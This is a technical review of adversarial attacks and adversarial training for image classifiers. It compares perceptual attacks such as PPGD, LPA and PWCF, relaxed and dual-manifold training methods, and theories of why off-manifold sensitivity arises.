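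*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives each constraint its own weight and adjusts the weights along with the image, instead of searching over fixed values. The attack raises a weight for as long as the image violates the corresponding constraint. The constraints come from SSIM, an older measure of image similarity that uses no neural network. Because the problem is non-convex, the method still isn't guaranteed to find the solution.

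### What each attack costs

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is adversarial training against the neural perceptual threat model, and it must run an attack on every batch of training images. PPGD and LPA are too slow for this, so Laidlaw and colleagues train with Fast-LPA, a simplified version of LPA. Fast-LPA runs once, raising $\lambda$ from about 1 to 10 during the run, and omits the final projection.

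An attack's compute can be measured by the number of passes it makes through the network. A forward pass computes the outputs and a backward pass computes gradients. The table gives Laidlaw and colleagues' counts when the classifier is also used to measure the distance. $T$ is the number of steps, $K = 5$ the number of conjugate gradient iterations, $S = 5$ the number of rounds in LPA and $n = 10$ the number of bisection steps.

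| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total for $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | $T$ | $T$ | 20 |
| Fast-LPA | $2T + 1$ | $T + 1$ | 32 |
| LPA | $2ST + n + 2$ | $ST + n + 2$ | 174 |
| PPGD | $T(K + n + 4)$ | $T(K + n + 3)$ | 370 |

The backward-pass counts for LPA and PPGD look too high because they include passes for the projection. The projection uses bisection, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as needing only forward passes. Without the projection's backward passes, the totals are 162 for LPA and 260 for PPGD, still far more than for PGD.

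Fast-LPA needs only 60% more passes than PGD. PAT took about 12 hours on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card and about five days on ImageNet-100 with four. With PPGD instead of Fast-LPA, the CIFAR-10 run alone would have taken several days.

### What the approximations do to a test

Laidlaw and colleagues ran both attacks with both projections on one PAT-trained ImageNet-100 classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The bounds are again 0.25 for the classifier's own distance and 0.5 for AlexNet's.

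| Attack | Distance from | Bisection | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | the classifier | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2 | 28.7 |
| LPA | the classifier | 39.6 | 53.8 |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2 | 2.4 |

The two AlexNet rows use the same classifier, distance and bound, so all four of their figures estimate the same robust accuracy, yet they range from 2.4% to 45.2%. Anyone who ran only PPGD with bisection would conclude that the classifier withstands nearly half of attacks, when it withstands almost none.

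Newton's method gives stronger attacks when the distance comes from AlexNet, as the two-pixel example would suggest, but weaker ones when it comes from the classifier itself. This may be because the same activations then determine both the distance and the predicted label, so the quickest way to reduce the distance also tends to undo the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues name each projection in different parts of their appendix as the one they used throughout, but their main result of 2.4% comes from Newton's method.

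Comparison with a later method, PWCF, shows how much these attacks still miss. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) introduced PWCF, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended it. PWCF keeps the original constraint and passes the whole problem to PyGRANSO, a general solver that handles functions with kinks. At each iteration, PyGRANSO builds a simplified local model of the loss and the constraint, uses it to compute a step, and tests how far along that step to go. It stops when the constraint violation and an estimate of the remaining room for improvement are both below a set tolerance, whereas PPGD and LPA stop after a fixed number of steps.

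PWCF makes this practical with two adjustments. Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, which adds a separate limit for each value. PWCF replaces these with a single limit by requiring that the combined length of all violations be zero. It also caps the loss at 0.01, because any positive margin already means success. Without the cap, the solver tends to keep raising the loss when it should be returning to the allowed set.

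Liang and colleagues compared the attacks on the ImageNet-100 validation set, using a classifier trained by PAT with AlexNet's distance and a bound of 0.5. With the margin loss, PPGD succeeded within the bound on 38.5% of images, Fast-LPA on 56.8%, LPA on 97.0% and PWCF on 100%. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the success rates fell to 25.5% for PPGD, 3.54% for Fast-LPA, 80.5% for LPA and 93.6% for PWCF. 41.6% of Fast-LPA's results were outside the bound with the margin loss, and 73.8% were outside it with cross-entropy.

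LPA is therefore a fairly good test when it uses the margin loss, though it still makes classifiers look slightly more robust than they are. PPGD's figure is less certain because it seems to depend heavily on the attack's settings. Laidlaw and colleagues' own PPGD succeeded on 68.9% of images at the same bound, leaving an AlexNet-trained PAT model with 31.1% accuracy.

PWCF can also search for the smallest perceptual change that fools the classifier. On all 85 images that Liang and colleagues tried, this change was much smaller than 0.5, so they conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable bound. But a small distance to the nearest error mainly shows that the classifier is fragile. Whether the bound is reasonable depends on which changes people notice.

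PWCF's main disadvantage is that it is slow. On $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ problems it takes about ten times as long as the improved PGD in AutoAttack, and Liang and colleagues consider it unsuitable for training. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark that tests classifiers against many attacks, uses PPGD and LPA for its LPIPS tests. It runs them for 40 steps, compared with 20 for most other attacks.

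### Training beyond the stated bound

Fast-LPA doesn't project, so PAT trains partly on images outside its own threat model. Laidlaw and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a projection to PAT on CIFAR-10, using the classifier being trained to compute the distance. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the attacks in it were not used in training.

| Training | Clean | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
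|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection, bound 0.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| Projection, bound 0.5 | 83.9 | 35.7 | 38.5 | 17.9 | 73.3 | 5.8 |
| No projection, bound 0.4 | 84.1 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 67.4 | 4.9 |

With the projection, union accuracy falls from 21.9% to 5.8%. The whole drop comes from StAdv, the attack that warps the image. Accuracy under the other three attacks rises by two to six points.

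Laidlaw and colleagues explain that omitting the projection enlarges the effective bound. To check this, they trained without projection at a bound of 0.4 and found that the results closely matched those with projection at 0.5. The clean and union accuracies do match closely, but the accuracies against separate attacks match less well, with gaps of up to 7.6 points. A more direct check would be to keep the projection and raise the bound until the union accuracy recovered, but they do not report this.

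The explanation is nevertheless plausible, and it fits the large share of Fast-LPA results that Liang and colleagues found outside the bound. It implies that part of PAT's broad robustness comes from training on larger changes than the stated bound of 0.5. The robustness results still hold, because the tests use other attacks with their own limits. But the stated bound poorly describes what the classifier trained on, and someone who implemented the threat model faithfully would get a much worse result.

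Other details of the approximate attack matter almost as much. Union accuracy drops to 8.1% if $\lambda$ is not increased and to 17.2% if the step size is constant, but it is 19.6% with both changes. PAT also skips images that the classifier already gets wrong. Attacking every image raises union accuracy to 26.8% but lowers clean accuracy to 74.5%.

Weak attacks in training also raise a theoretical concern. Adversarial training updates the network's weights as if the attack had found the worst image in the set. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the attack has found that image, but Liang and colleagues point out that the update can be misleading when the attack falls well short of the worst case.

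### Relaxing the image away

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found a relaxation that takes much less computation by perturbing the features instead of the image. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), was designed to help classifiers cope with common corruptions, which are random distortions such as noise, blur and fog.

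Suppose that the distance uses a single layer of the classifier itself. The classifier is then $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ computes the features and $h$ does the rest. Write $u$ for the change in the features. The attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta,\, u} \; L\big(h(\phi(x) + u),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert u \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon, \quad u = \phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x).$$

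So far, only the notation has changed. Kireev and colleagues then drop the last condition, which requires that some altered image produce the feature change $u$. The search is now over an ordinary $L_2$ ball in feature space, where the best small step is the normalised gradient and projection takes one line of arithmetic.

In the two-pixel example, RLAT finds PPGD's best step without any conjugate gradient iterations. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is $(0.1, 1)$. A step of length 1 along it is about $(0.0995, 0.995)$, and the pixel change that produces this feature change is $(0.010, 0.995)$, as before.

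This works because every feature change in the example corresponds to some pixel change, which may not be true in a real network. If an image is a single number $x$ and its features are $(x, x)$, no change to $x$ can raise one feature and lower the other, but RLAT allows the change $(0.5, -0.5)$. RLAT's feature changes stay within a bound but may not correspond to any image. Fast-LPA does produce real images, though they may lie outside the bound. An invertible map from images to features would remove this mismatch. A 2021 proposal uses an invertible generator and a change of variables to avoid the relaxation.

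LPIPS combines several layers, so RLAT relaxes the constraint further by limiting the change in each layer separately instead of the total change across all layers. If every layer reaches its limit, six layers can together reach $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ times the original bound. Kireev and colleagues also set the limits by their own rule, based on each layer's size and depth, because the published LPIPS weights do not apply to a network that is still in training. An RLAT bound therefore has no simple equivalent in LPIPS distance.

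A training step works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network with no perturbation and compute the gradient of the loss at the input and at five later layers.
2. At each of these six places, set the perturbation to its maximum length in the direction of the gradient.
3. Run the image through again with all six perturbations added, and update the weights.

On CIFAR-10 this took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for PAT, 1.3 for adversarial training on pixel balls and 0.8 for ordinary training.

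RLAT also improves robustness to real perceptual attacks. Under LPA on CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues' RLAT classifier was more robust than their PAT classifier and than one trained on a small $L_2$ ball. However, they had tuned all three for accuracy on corrupted images, which favours much smaller perturbations than Laidlaw and colleagues used. The comparison shows that this less compute-intensive relaxation works, but not that it would beat a PAT classifier tuned to resist attacks.

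On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 74.6% with ordinary training to 83.4% with the $L_2$ ball and 84.1% with RLAT. PAT reached 80.6% in one of the paper's tables and 82.4% in another. The differences were smaller on ImageNet-100, where accuracy was 47.5% with ordinary training, 48.4% with the $L_2$ ball and 48.8% with RLAT. Most of the benefit comes from adversarial training with a small budget, and RLAT's perceptual distance adds less than one percentage point.

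### Later variations

Some later methods add searches under the same constraint. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) combines PAT with a penalty on how far apart the features of two permitted images can be. Computing this penalty exactly requires finding the two images within the LPIPS bound whose features are farthest apart, which is no easier than finding the worst single image. The combination still improves on PAT's accuracy under LPIPS attacks by 21%.

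*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses LPIPS only to guide an attack confined to an $L_\infty$ ball. At budgets such as 24/255 or 32/255, ordinary $L_\infty$ attacks can visibly change what a picture shows. The method subtracts the LPIPS distance, with a fixed weight of about 1, from the loss that PGD maximises, and the resulting images look much more like the originals. It needs no search over weights and no LPIPS projection, because clipping the pixels enforces the only hard limit. But that limit excludes large pixel changes that people would not notice.

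## What changes when the manifold constraint is dropped?

Dropping the manifold constraint gives the attacker many more directions to move in, but the distance limit that replaces it rules out some long moves. An attacker confined to a $k$-dimensional manifold with a small latent budget can reach only a patch of at most $k$ dimensions. The set of images within a small LPIPS distance has as many dimensions as an image has pixel values, because any sufficiently faint change to any pixel stays within the limit. For CIFAR-10, that is 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for the images of a class. An image picked at random from within the LPIPS limit almost certainly lies off the manifold.

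Neither threat model's set of allowed images has to contain the other's. Two very different 5s can both lie on the manifold but be far apart in LPIPS, while a 5 with faint background noise added can stay within the LPIPS limit of the original but lie off the manifold.

### The price of leaving the line

In the two-dimensional example, the data lie on the horizontal axis and the classifier outputs the sign of $x_1 + 10x_2$. Suppose that the perceptual distance compares the features

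$$\phi(x) = (x_1,\; c\,x_2),$$

where $c$ is the price of leaving the line. Moving up by 1 then costs as much as moving sideways by $c$. The images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $(1, 0)$ form an ellipse that extends $\varepsilon$ to either side and $\varepsilon/c$ up and down. An on-manifold attacker with a latent budget of $\varepsilon$ has only the horizontal line through the middle of the ellipse.

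To flip the classifier's output, the attacker has to lower the score from 1 to 0. Measured in the features, the score's gradient is $(1, 10/c)$, so the perceptual distance to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 100/c^2}}.$$

| Price $c$ | Distance to the boundary | Vertical reach when $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.0995 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.002 |

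The classifier is the same in every row, but it appears about a hundred times as robust in the last row as in the first. A penalty of 1 on off-axis movement gives the ordinary $L_2$ ball. At a penalty of 100, the distance is almost 1, which is how far an attacker confined to the axis must move, so a very high penalty recovers the on-manifold threat model.

A small $c$ leaves a blind spot, because moving off the line barely changes the distance. At $c = 0.1$, the ellipse includes points 2 units above the line. Real networks have similar blind spots. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues study large changes to an image that leave a network's activations almost the same.

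### What training learns about the extra direction

Suppose the classifier's score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and training must learn both weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is zero at every point the exact generator can produce. On-manifold training therefore leaves $w_2$ at its initial value, however strong the latent attack is. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) proves that in linear regression on data from a subspace, the weights for directions off the subspace also keep their initial values.

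Under the perceptual threat model, the worst point in the ellipse lowers the score of a positive example by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2/c^2}.$$

For any finite $c$, this loss is smallest when $w_2 = 0$, so training now pushes $w_2$ toward zero. The push weakens as $c$ grows. With $w_1 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, reducing $w_2$ from 10 to 0 raises the worst-case score by 1.81 at $c = 1$, by 0.083 at $c = 10$ and by 0.001 at $c = 100$. When $c$ is very large, training therefore has little effect on $w_2$ in practice, even though the loss still determines its value in theory.

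Adding random noise to the data can also determine the weight, but inefficiently. He and colleagues show that with noise of size $\sigma$ off the subspace, the weight learned from $N$ samples is of order $1/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$. If $\sigma$ is 0.01, it takes about 10,000 samples to bring the weight down to around 1. Gradient descent also slows in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. Adversarial training avoids the sampling problem in the example because it moves every point in the direction that increases the loss most.

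### What the example leaves out

The example has only one direction off the manifold. If there were 3,052, as there would be for a CIFAR-10 class whose manifold has 20 dimensions, and the classifier gave each a weight of 10, the distance to the boundary at $c = 100$ would fall from 0.995 to 0.18. Restoring it would require raising $c$ to about 5,500. Small sensitivities in many directions add up to a large one, so a value of $c$ that looks high for any single direction may be far too low overall.

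Real perceptual distances don't weight all changes equally either. LPIPS is far more sensitive to some than to others, and the changes it is most sensitive to aren't necessarily the ones that leave the manifold.

The label in the example never depends on $x_2$, so a classifier can ignore $x_2$ without losing accuracy. But in a photograph, a large change off the manifold could hide the object. Real manifolds are also curved, and a perceptual ball around one image may reach another part of the manifold where the label is different. He et al. note a related problem on curved manifolds, where uniform noise can give nearby points conflicting labels.

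### Do trained networks keep the leftover weights?

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons, of which only the first layer's weights are trained. The inputs have $d$ numbers, and the data lie in a linear subspace that leaves $\ell$ directions unused. As with $w_2$, training never changes the part of each neuron's weights that points off the subspace. At any point on the subspace, the gradient in the unused directions then has, with high probability, a length of at least

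$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2d}},$$

where $k$ is the number of neurons active at that point. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, with 20-dimensional data and half of the neurons active, this is about 0.5. More training data from the same subspace would not lower the bound.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues prove a second theorem, which constructs one direction off the subspace that, with the right sign and length, flips the network's output at many points. But this theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which at CIFAR-10's size allows at most eight hidden neurons. The gradient theorem has no such restriction, so it is more informative about networks of realistic width. Starting from smaller weights or penalising large ones makes the network more robust off the subspace, without requiring a generator or an attack.

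Both theorems require data with no variation off a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues find that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The remaining 5% gives training at least a weak signal in the other directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* bases a different explanation on this signal. In its account, the low-variance directions carry subtle features that a classifier needs when the high-variance directions don't separate the classes. Standard optimisers learn these features slowly, so training can leave the network vulnerable. If this is right, the best weight on off-manifold directions isn't always zero, and a threat model that pushes it to zero would reduce accuracy.

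### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues proposed in 2021 that training itself produces the sensitivity off the manifold. In their dimpled manifold model, the decision boundary first moves close to the manifold. Then, while staying close to it, the boundary bends into shallow dimples that pass just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other. The boundary in the two-dimensional example has this shape, since it runs 0.1 below the point $(1, 0)$ and 0.1 above the point $(-1, 0)$. The steeper the score is vertically, the shallower the dimples can be, which makes neighbouring clusters easier to separate.

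Some evidence supports the two phases. When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. The model also explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The training deepens the dimples, which forces the boundary to turn more sharply between clusters, and the boundary may miss small clusters.

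If training tends to produce steep vertical gradients, adversarial perturbations should point off the manifold more than random vectors do. The table gives the results of Shamir and colleagues' projection experiments. The first two columns show the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its part along the manifold, so a higher number means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular.

| Dataset | Ratio for attacks | Ratio for random vectors | Share of the attack's effect from the on-manifold part | Distance an on-manifold attack needs, relative to a free one |
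|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 2% | 5.7 times |

The last two columns add little support because they mostly restate the first. If the classifier's scores are roughly linear near the image and the attack follows their gradient, a ratio of $R$ implies that the on-manifold part has $1/R^2$ of the effect. That gives 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the measured shares. It also implies that an attack confined to the manifold has to go $R$ times as far, which fits the measurements too. The experiments therefore amount to one finding about the angle between the attack and the manifold, and only on CIFAR-10 is that angle closer to perpendicular than chance would make it. These networks seem to be about as sensitive to an average direction on the manifold as to one off it, and attacks leave the manifold because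 most directions do. Leftover random weights would explain this at least as well as dimples.

The estimate of the manifold is also rough. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Shamir and colleagues estimated it with autoencoders trained on only two classes. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the original images, while the attack needed a perturbation of only about 0.30. Calculated from the mean squared error they report, the gap would be nearer 0.55, which is still larger than the perturbation.

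The best-known rival explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but go unnoticed by people. They trained a network only on adversarially altered images labelled with the attack's target class, such as birds labelled as cats. The network still classified ordinary test images accurately, which suggests that the perturbations contain real information about the classes. Shamir and colleagues reply that the altered birds lie on the same side of the boundary as real cats, so the new network learns a similar boundary. They consider the two accounts compatible except on adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues hold that adversarial training makes a network use different features, whereas in the dimpled model the boundary stays much the same and only the dimples get deeper.

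Salvatore and colleagues object that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues found some on it. This is a fair objection to any theory that attributes adversarial examples only to the lack of data off the manifold. It is weaker against the dimpled model, which allows on-manifold examples at greater distances. The two kinds of example may also have different uses in training. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues report in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* that off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold ones improve generalisation.

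### How much of image space does a class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues' own explanation, published in March 2026, is based on the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images nothing like the data. They started from random noise and changed it until a network gave the chosen class more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the participation ratio of the resulting images, which counts the directions in which a set varies substantially. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. They call this mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

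A set that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a $D$-dimensional space. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds $1/6$ to its expected squared distance from a random point. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one of the size they chose.

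Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, this dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. It was still about 250 in even the most robust networks. In those networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, while most other samples looked like noise. The fall in dimension would be expected if adversarial training puts a finite penalty on leaving the manifold.

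The comparison with people is less convincing because it compares every image that a network accepts with actual photographs only, and people would also recognise a cat under faint noise. Strictly speaking, the set of images that people call cats therefore also has full dimension, as the perceptual threat model assumes, so a classifier can agree with people without confining a class to the data manifold. This doesn't explain the gap between 3,060 and 10, because faint noise barely changes the participation ratio.

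The sampling method may also inflate the measured dimension. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and if a small change is enough to make the network confident, the finished images keep nearly all of that variation. This probably happens with the least robust networks, since the distance from the starting noise falls towards zero as the measured dimension rises. For CLIP, a string of gibberish gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom". The measurement is good evidence that ordinary networks confidently classify images close to almost any noise, but weaker evidence about the volume or shape of the sets.

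### One formula for both threat models

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, provides a way to write both threat models in the same form. The theory starts from data on a manifold and a score that is positive as long as the label is right. It adds a gauge $p$, which measures the size of a change, and a set $\mathcal{A}_x$ of paths that an attack may take from $x$. The escape energy of $x$ is the smallest change with which a permitted path reaches a score of zero:

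$$\varphi(x) = \inf_{\xi \in \mathcal{A}_x} p(x, \xi_{\text{end}}),$$

where $\xi_{\text{end}}$ is the point at which the path $\xi$ first reaches that score. The vulnerable mass at a budget $\delta$ is the share of the data with $\varphi(x) \le \delta$.

Under both threat models, attacks start from points on the manifold. Dropping the constraint changes only where an attack may move from those points and how that movement is measured. A perceptual attack therefore needs no generator, because the test photographs supply the starting points and the attack never has to return to the manifold.

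Suppose the data in the two-dimensional example are spread evenly between $-2$ and 2 on the axis, and the budget is 0.1. If paths must stay on the axis, 5% of the data are vulnerable. If paths may leave it, the share is 7% at a price of 10, 50% at a price of 1 and 100% at a price of 0.1. Huang proves that, under regularity assumptions, the newly vulnerable mass grows as a power of the added budget. In the example the power is 1 at every price, so the vulnerable share grows linearly until it includes all the data, and the price changes only the rate.

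The gauge has to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct change never measures more than the total for the same change made in two steps. LPIPS as Laidlaw and colleagues define it satisfies this, but the original squared version does not, because two steps of length 1 in the same direction total 2 when squared, while the direct change measures 4. The theory also separates whether a short path exists from whether an attack can find it. Huang reports no experiments and takes the gauge as given, so the theory can compare gauges but can't determine which one matches human vision.

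## Does on-manifold training protect against new attacks?

On-manifold training alone gives a network little protection against new attacks. Lin and colleagues ran the main experiment in 2020 on OM-ImageNet, their dataset of photographs remade as images that a StyleGAN can generate. Adding on-manifold training to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under six unseen attacks by about six percentage points on average, but it isn't clear that the manifold caused the gain.

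They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the remade images for up to 20 passes through the data. Ordinary adversarial training (AT) used five PGD steps and an $L_\infty$ pixel budget of 4/255. On-manifold adversarial training (OM-AT) used five PGD steps on the latent code with a budget of 0.02. The test attacks used the same budgets but took 50 steps.

### Each method misses the other's attack

The table gives accuracy in per cent on remade test images.

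| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AT | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| OM-AT | 78.1 | 0.25 | 27.5 |

OM-AT has the best clean accuracy of the three, but its accuracy drops to nearly zero under the pixel attack. Testing with only a one-step pixel attack would have understated this weakness, because the same network keeps 21.7% accuracy against it.

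OM-AT fails because training within the generator's range does little to reduce the network's sensitivity to changes that move an input outside that range, as in the two-dimensional example. On OM-ImageNet, the latent attack can move an image in at most 7,168 of its 196,608 independent directions, while pixel PGD can use all of them.

AT fails for a different reason. A pixel attacker can move an image in any direction along the manifold, but only a short distance, whereas a small latent change can move it far outside the pixel ball. This probably happens on OM-ImageNet. PGD searches the pixel ball directly, so if the latent attack's images had stayed inside it, PGD should have found about as many errors. But PGD left AT with 38.9% accuracy and the latent attack left it with only 7.2%, so many of the successful latent changes must have produced larger pixel changes than AT trained the network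 to resist.

### Training on both

Since the two methods have complementary strengths, Lin and colleagues add their losses together. Dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT) minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i) + \delta),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \max_{\lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i + \zeta)),\, y_i\big) \Big],$$

where $w_i$ is the latent code of the $i$-th image, $g$ the generator, $\delta$ the change to the pixels and $\zeta$ the change to the code. Each update runs both attacks on every image in the batch and trains on the two results. No training image contains both kinds of change at once.

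DMAT keeps most of both benefits. Its clean accuracy is 78.0%, and it scores 37.9% under the pixel attack, one point below AT. Under the latent attack it scores 20.5%, well above AT but seven points below OM-AT.

Lin and colleagues then tested the networks on attacks that none of the networks had trained on, running each attack for 200 steps at a single strength. They left out the extreme strengths that Kang and colleagues had used. The six-attack averages here and below were calculated for this report, since the papers give only the accuracy for each attack.

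| Training | Fog | Snow | Elastic | Gabor | JPEG | $L_2$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| OM-AT | 22.4 | 28.4 | 48.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 18.5 |
| AT | 19.8 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 10.2 | 42.0 | 36.5 |
| DMAT | 31.8 | 51.2 | 56.1 | 51.6 | 14.3 | 51.4 | 42.7 |

OM-AT's average accuracy is only half of AT's, and it beats AT only on fog. DMAT beats AT on all six attacks, but unevenly, by 12.0 points on fog and 9.4 on $L_2$ but only 1.2 on Gabor. An attacker who can choose among the six still succeeds most of the time, because the JPEG attack alone limits union accuracy to at most 14.3% for DMAT and 10.2% for AT.

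### Photographs the generator never made

When the same networks classify the original test photographs, which the generator cannot reproduce exactly, average accuracy under the six attacks is 35.1% for AT and 41.3% for DMAT, nearly the same gap as on the remade images. DMAT is more accurate under five of the six attacks, while AT leads by 0.8 points under Gabor. Under pixel PGD, DMAT's disadvantage grows to 2.7 points (34.6% versus 37.3% for AT).

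DMAT's advantage therefore doesn't depend on testing with images the generator made. But every network here, including AT, was trained only on remade images. A reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper wanted a comparison with AT trained on the original photographs. Until someone runs it, the 41.3% doesn't show that DMAT is the better choice for someone training on ordinary photographs.

### Which half of the training does the work?

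Lin and colleagues vary DMAT's two budgets separately in their supplement. The table shows some of the results on remade images. The averages cover all six unseen attacks.

| Pixel budget | Latent budget | Clean | Fog | Gabor | JPEG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.02 | 78.0 | 31.8 | 51.6 | 14.3 | 42.7 |
| 4/255 | 0.01 | 77.3 | 26.4 | 51.6 | 13.2 | 40.4 |
| 4/255 | 0.005 | 76.2 | 22.4 | 50.0 | 13.8 | 37.9 |
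| 2/255 | 0.02 | 79.3 | 31.9 | 39.2 | 5.8 | 36.1 |
| 1/255 | 0.02 | 79.8 | 29.2 | 24.4 | 2.7 | 28.9 |

The robustness to fog comes mainly from the latent half. Cutting the latent budget to a quarter lowers it by more than nine points, while cutting the pixel budget to a quarter lowers it by less than three. Robustness to Gabor and JPEG drops sharply when the pixel budget shrinks but hardly changes when the latent budget does. This is probably because each half helps most against new attacks that resemble it. Fog changes large areas of a picture smoothly, as a generator can, whereas Gabor adds a fine texture that is closer to pixel noise.

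The table also suggests that DMAT's gain doesn't come mainly from training on more altered images. Even with a latent budget of 0.005, DMAT trains on two altered images for every one that AT uses, yet its average is only 1.4 points above AT's. Most of the gain appears only when the latent changes are larger.

A larger latent budget raises both clean accuracy and robustness to unseen attacks. A reviewer suspected that stronger latent attacks could improve clean accuracy only up to a point, and the OM-AT results support this. Clean accuracy is 80.8% with a one-step latent attack and 78.1% with a five-step one. Under unseen attacks, however, the five-step version averages 18.5%, compared with 10.5% for the one-step version.

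### Is it the manifold or the variety?

The reviewer who asked for the comparison on photographs also raised a more basic objection to Lin and colleagues' interpretation. AT trains on one kind of change and DMAT on two, so perhaps any second kind would have helped, whether or not it followed the manifold. As controls, the reviewer proposed AT on several pixel balls together and AT combined with worst-case rotations and translations.

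The control with several balls is the more informative of the two. Most changes within pixel balls move an image off the manifold, so if training on several balls matched DMAT, variety would be enough to explain the gain. A good result with rotations and translations would be harder to interpret, because a slightly rotated photograph is still plausible and so may lie on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues used such transformations as on-manifold changes when their learned generators were not good enough.

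Separating the two explanations would require training several networks on the same images, each with the pixel attack plus one other. The second attack would search the latent space for one network and an $L_1$ or $L_2$ ball for the others. The number of attack steps and the number of altered images would be the same for every network. The test would have to exclude every attack used to train any of them. If one network were trained on $L_2$ attacks, DMAT's 9.4-point gain on $L_2$ could no longer count as evidence. If the network trained with the latent attack did better than the others against the remaining attacks, that would support the manifold explanation.

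A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021), contains a partial test. It reports three more training methods on OM-ImageNet, none of which uses a generator. One adds mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. MART treats images that the network already misclassifies differently from the rest. TRADES trains on the original images and penalises changes in the network's prediction when an attack alters them.

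| Training | Uses a generator | Clean | Six-attack average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | no | 73.3 | 36.5 |
| AT with mixup | no | 76.8 | 39.3 |
| MART | no | 72.9 | 39.8 |
| TRADES | no | 72.3 | 41.1 |
| DMAT | yes | 78.0 | 42.7 |

TRADES trains only on pixel attacks, yet it closes nearly three quarters of the gap between AT and DMAT. Part of the remaining difference comes from DMAT's higher clean accuracy, since a network that misclassifies a clean image will rarely classify the attacked version correctly. Dividing the six-attack average by clean accuracy gives 57% for TRADES, 55% for DMAT and 50% for AT, so TRADES loses a smaller share of its clean accuracy to the unseen attacks than DMAT does.

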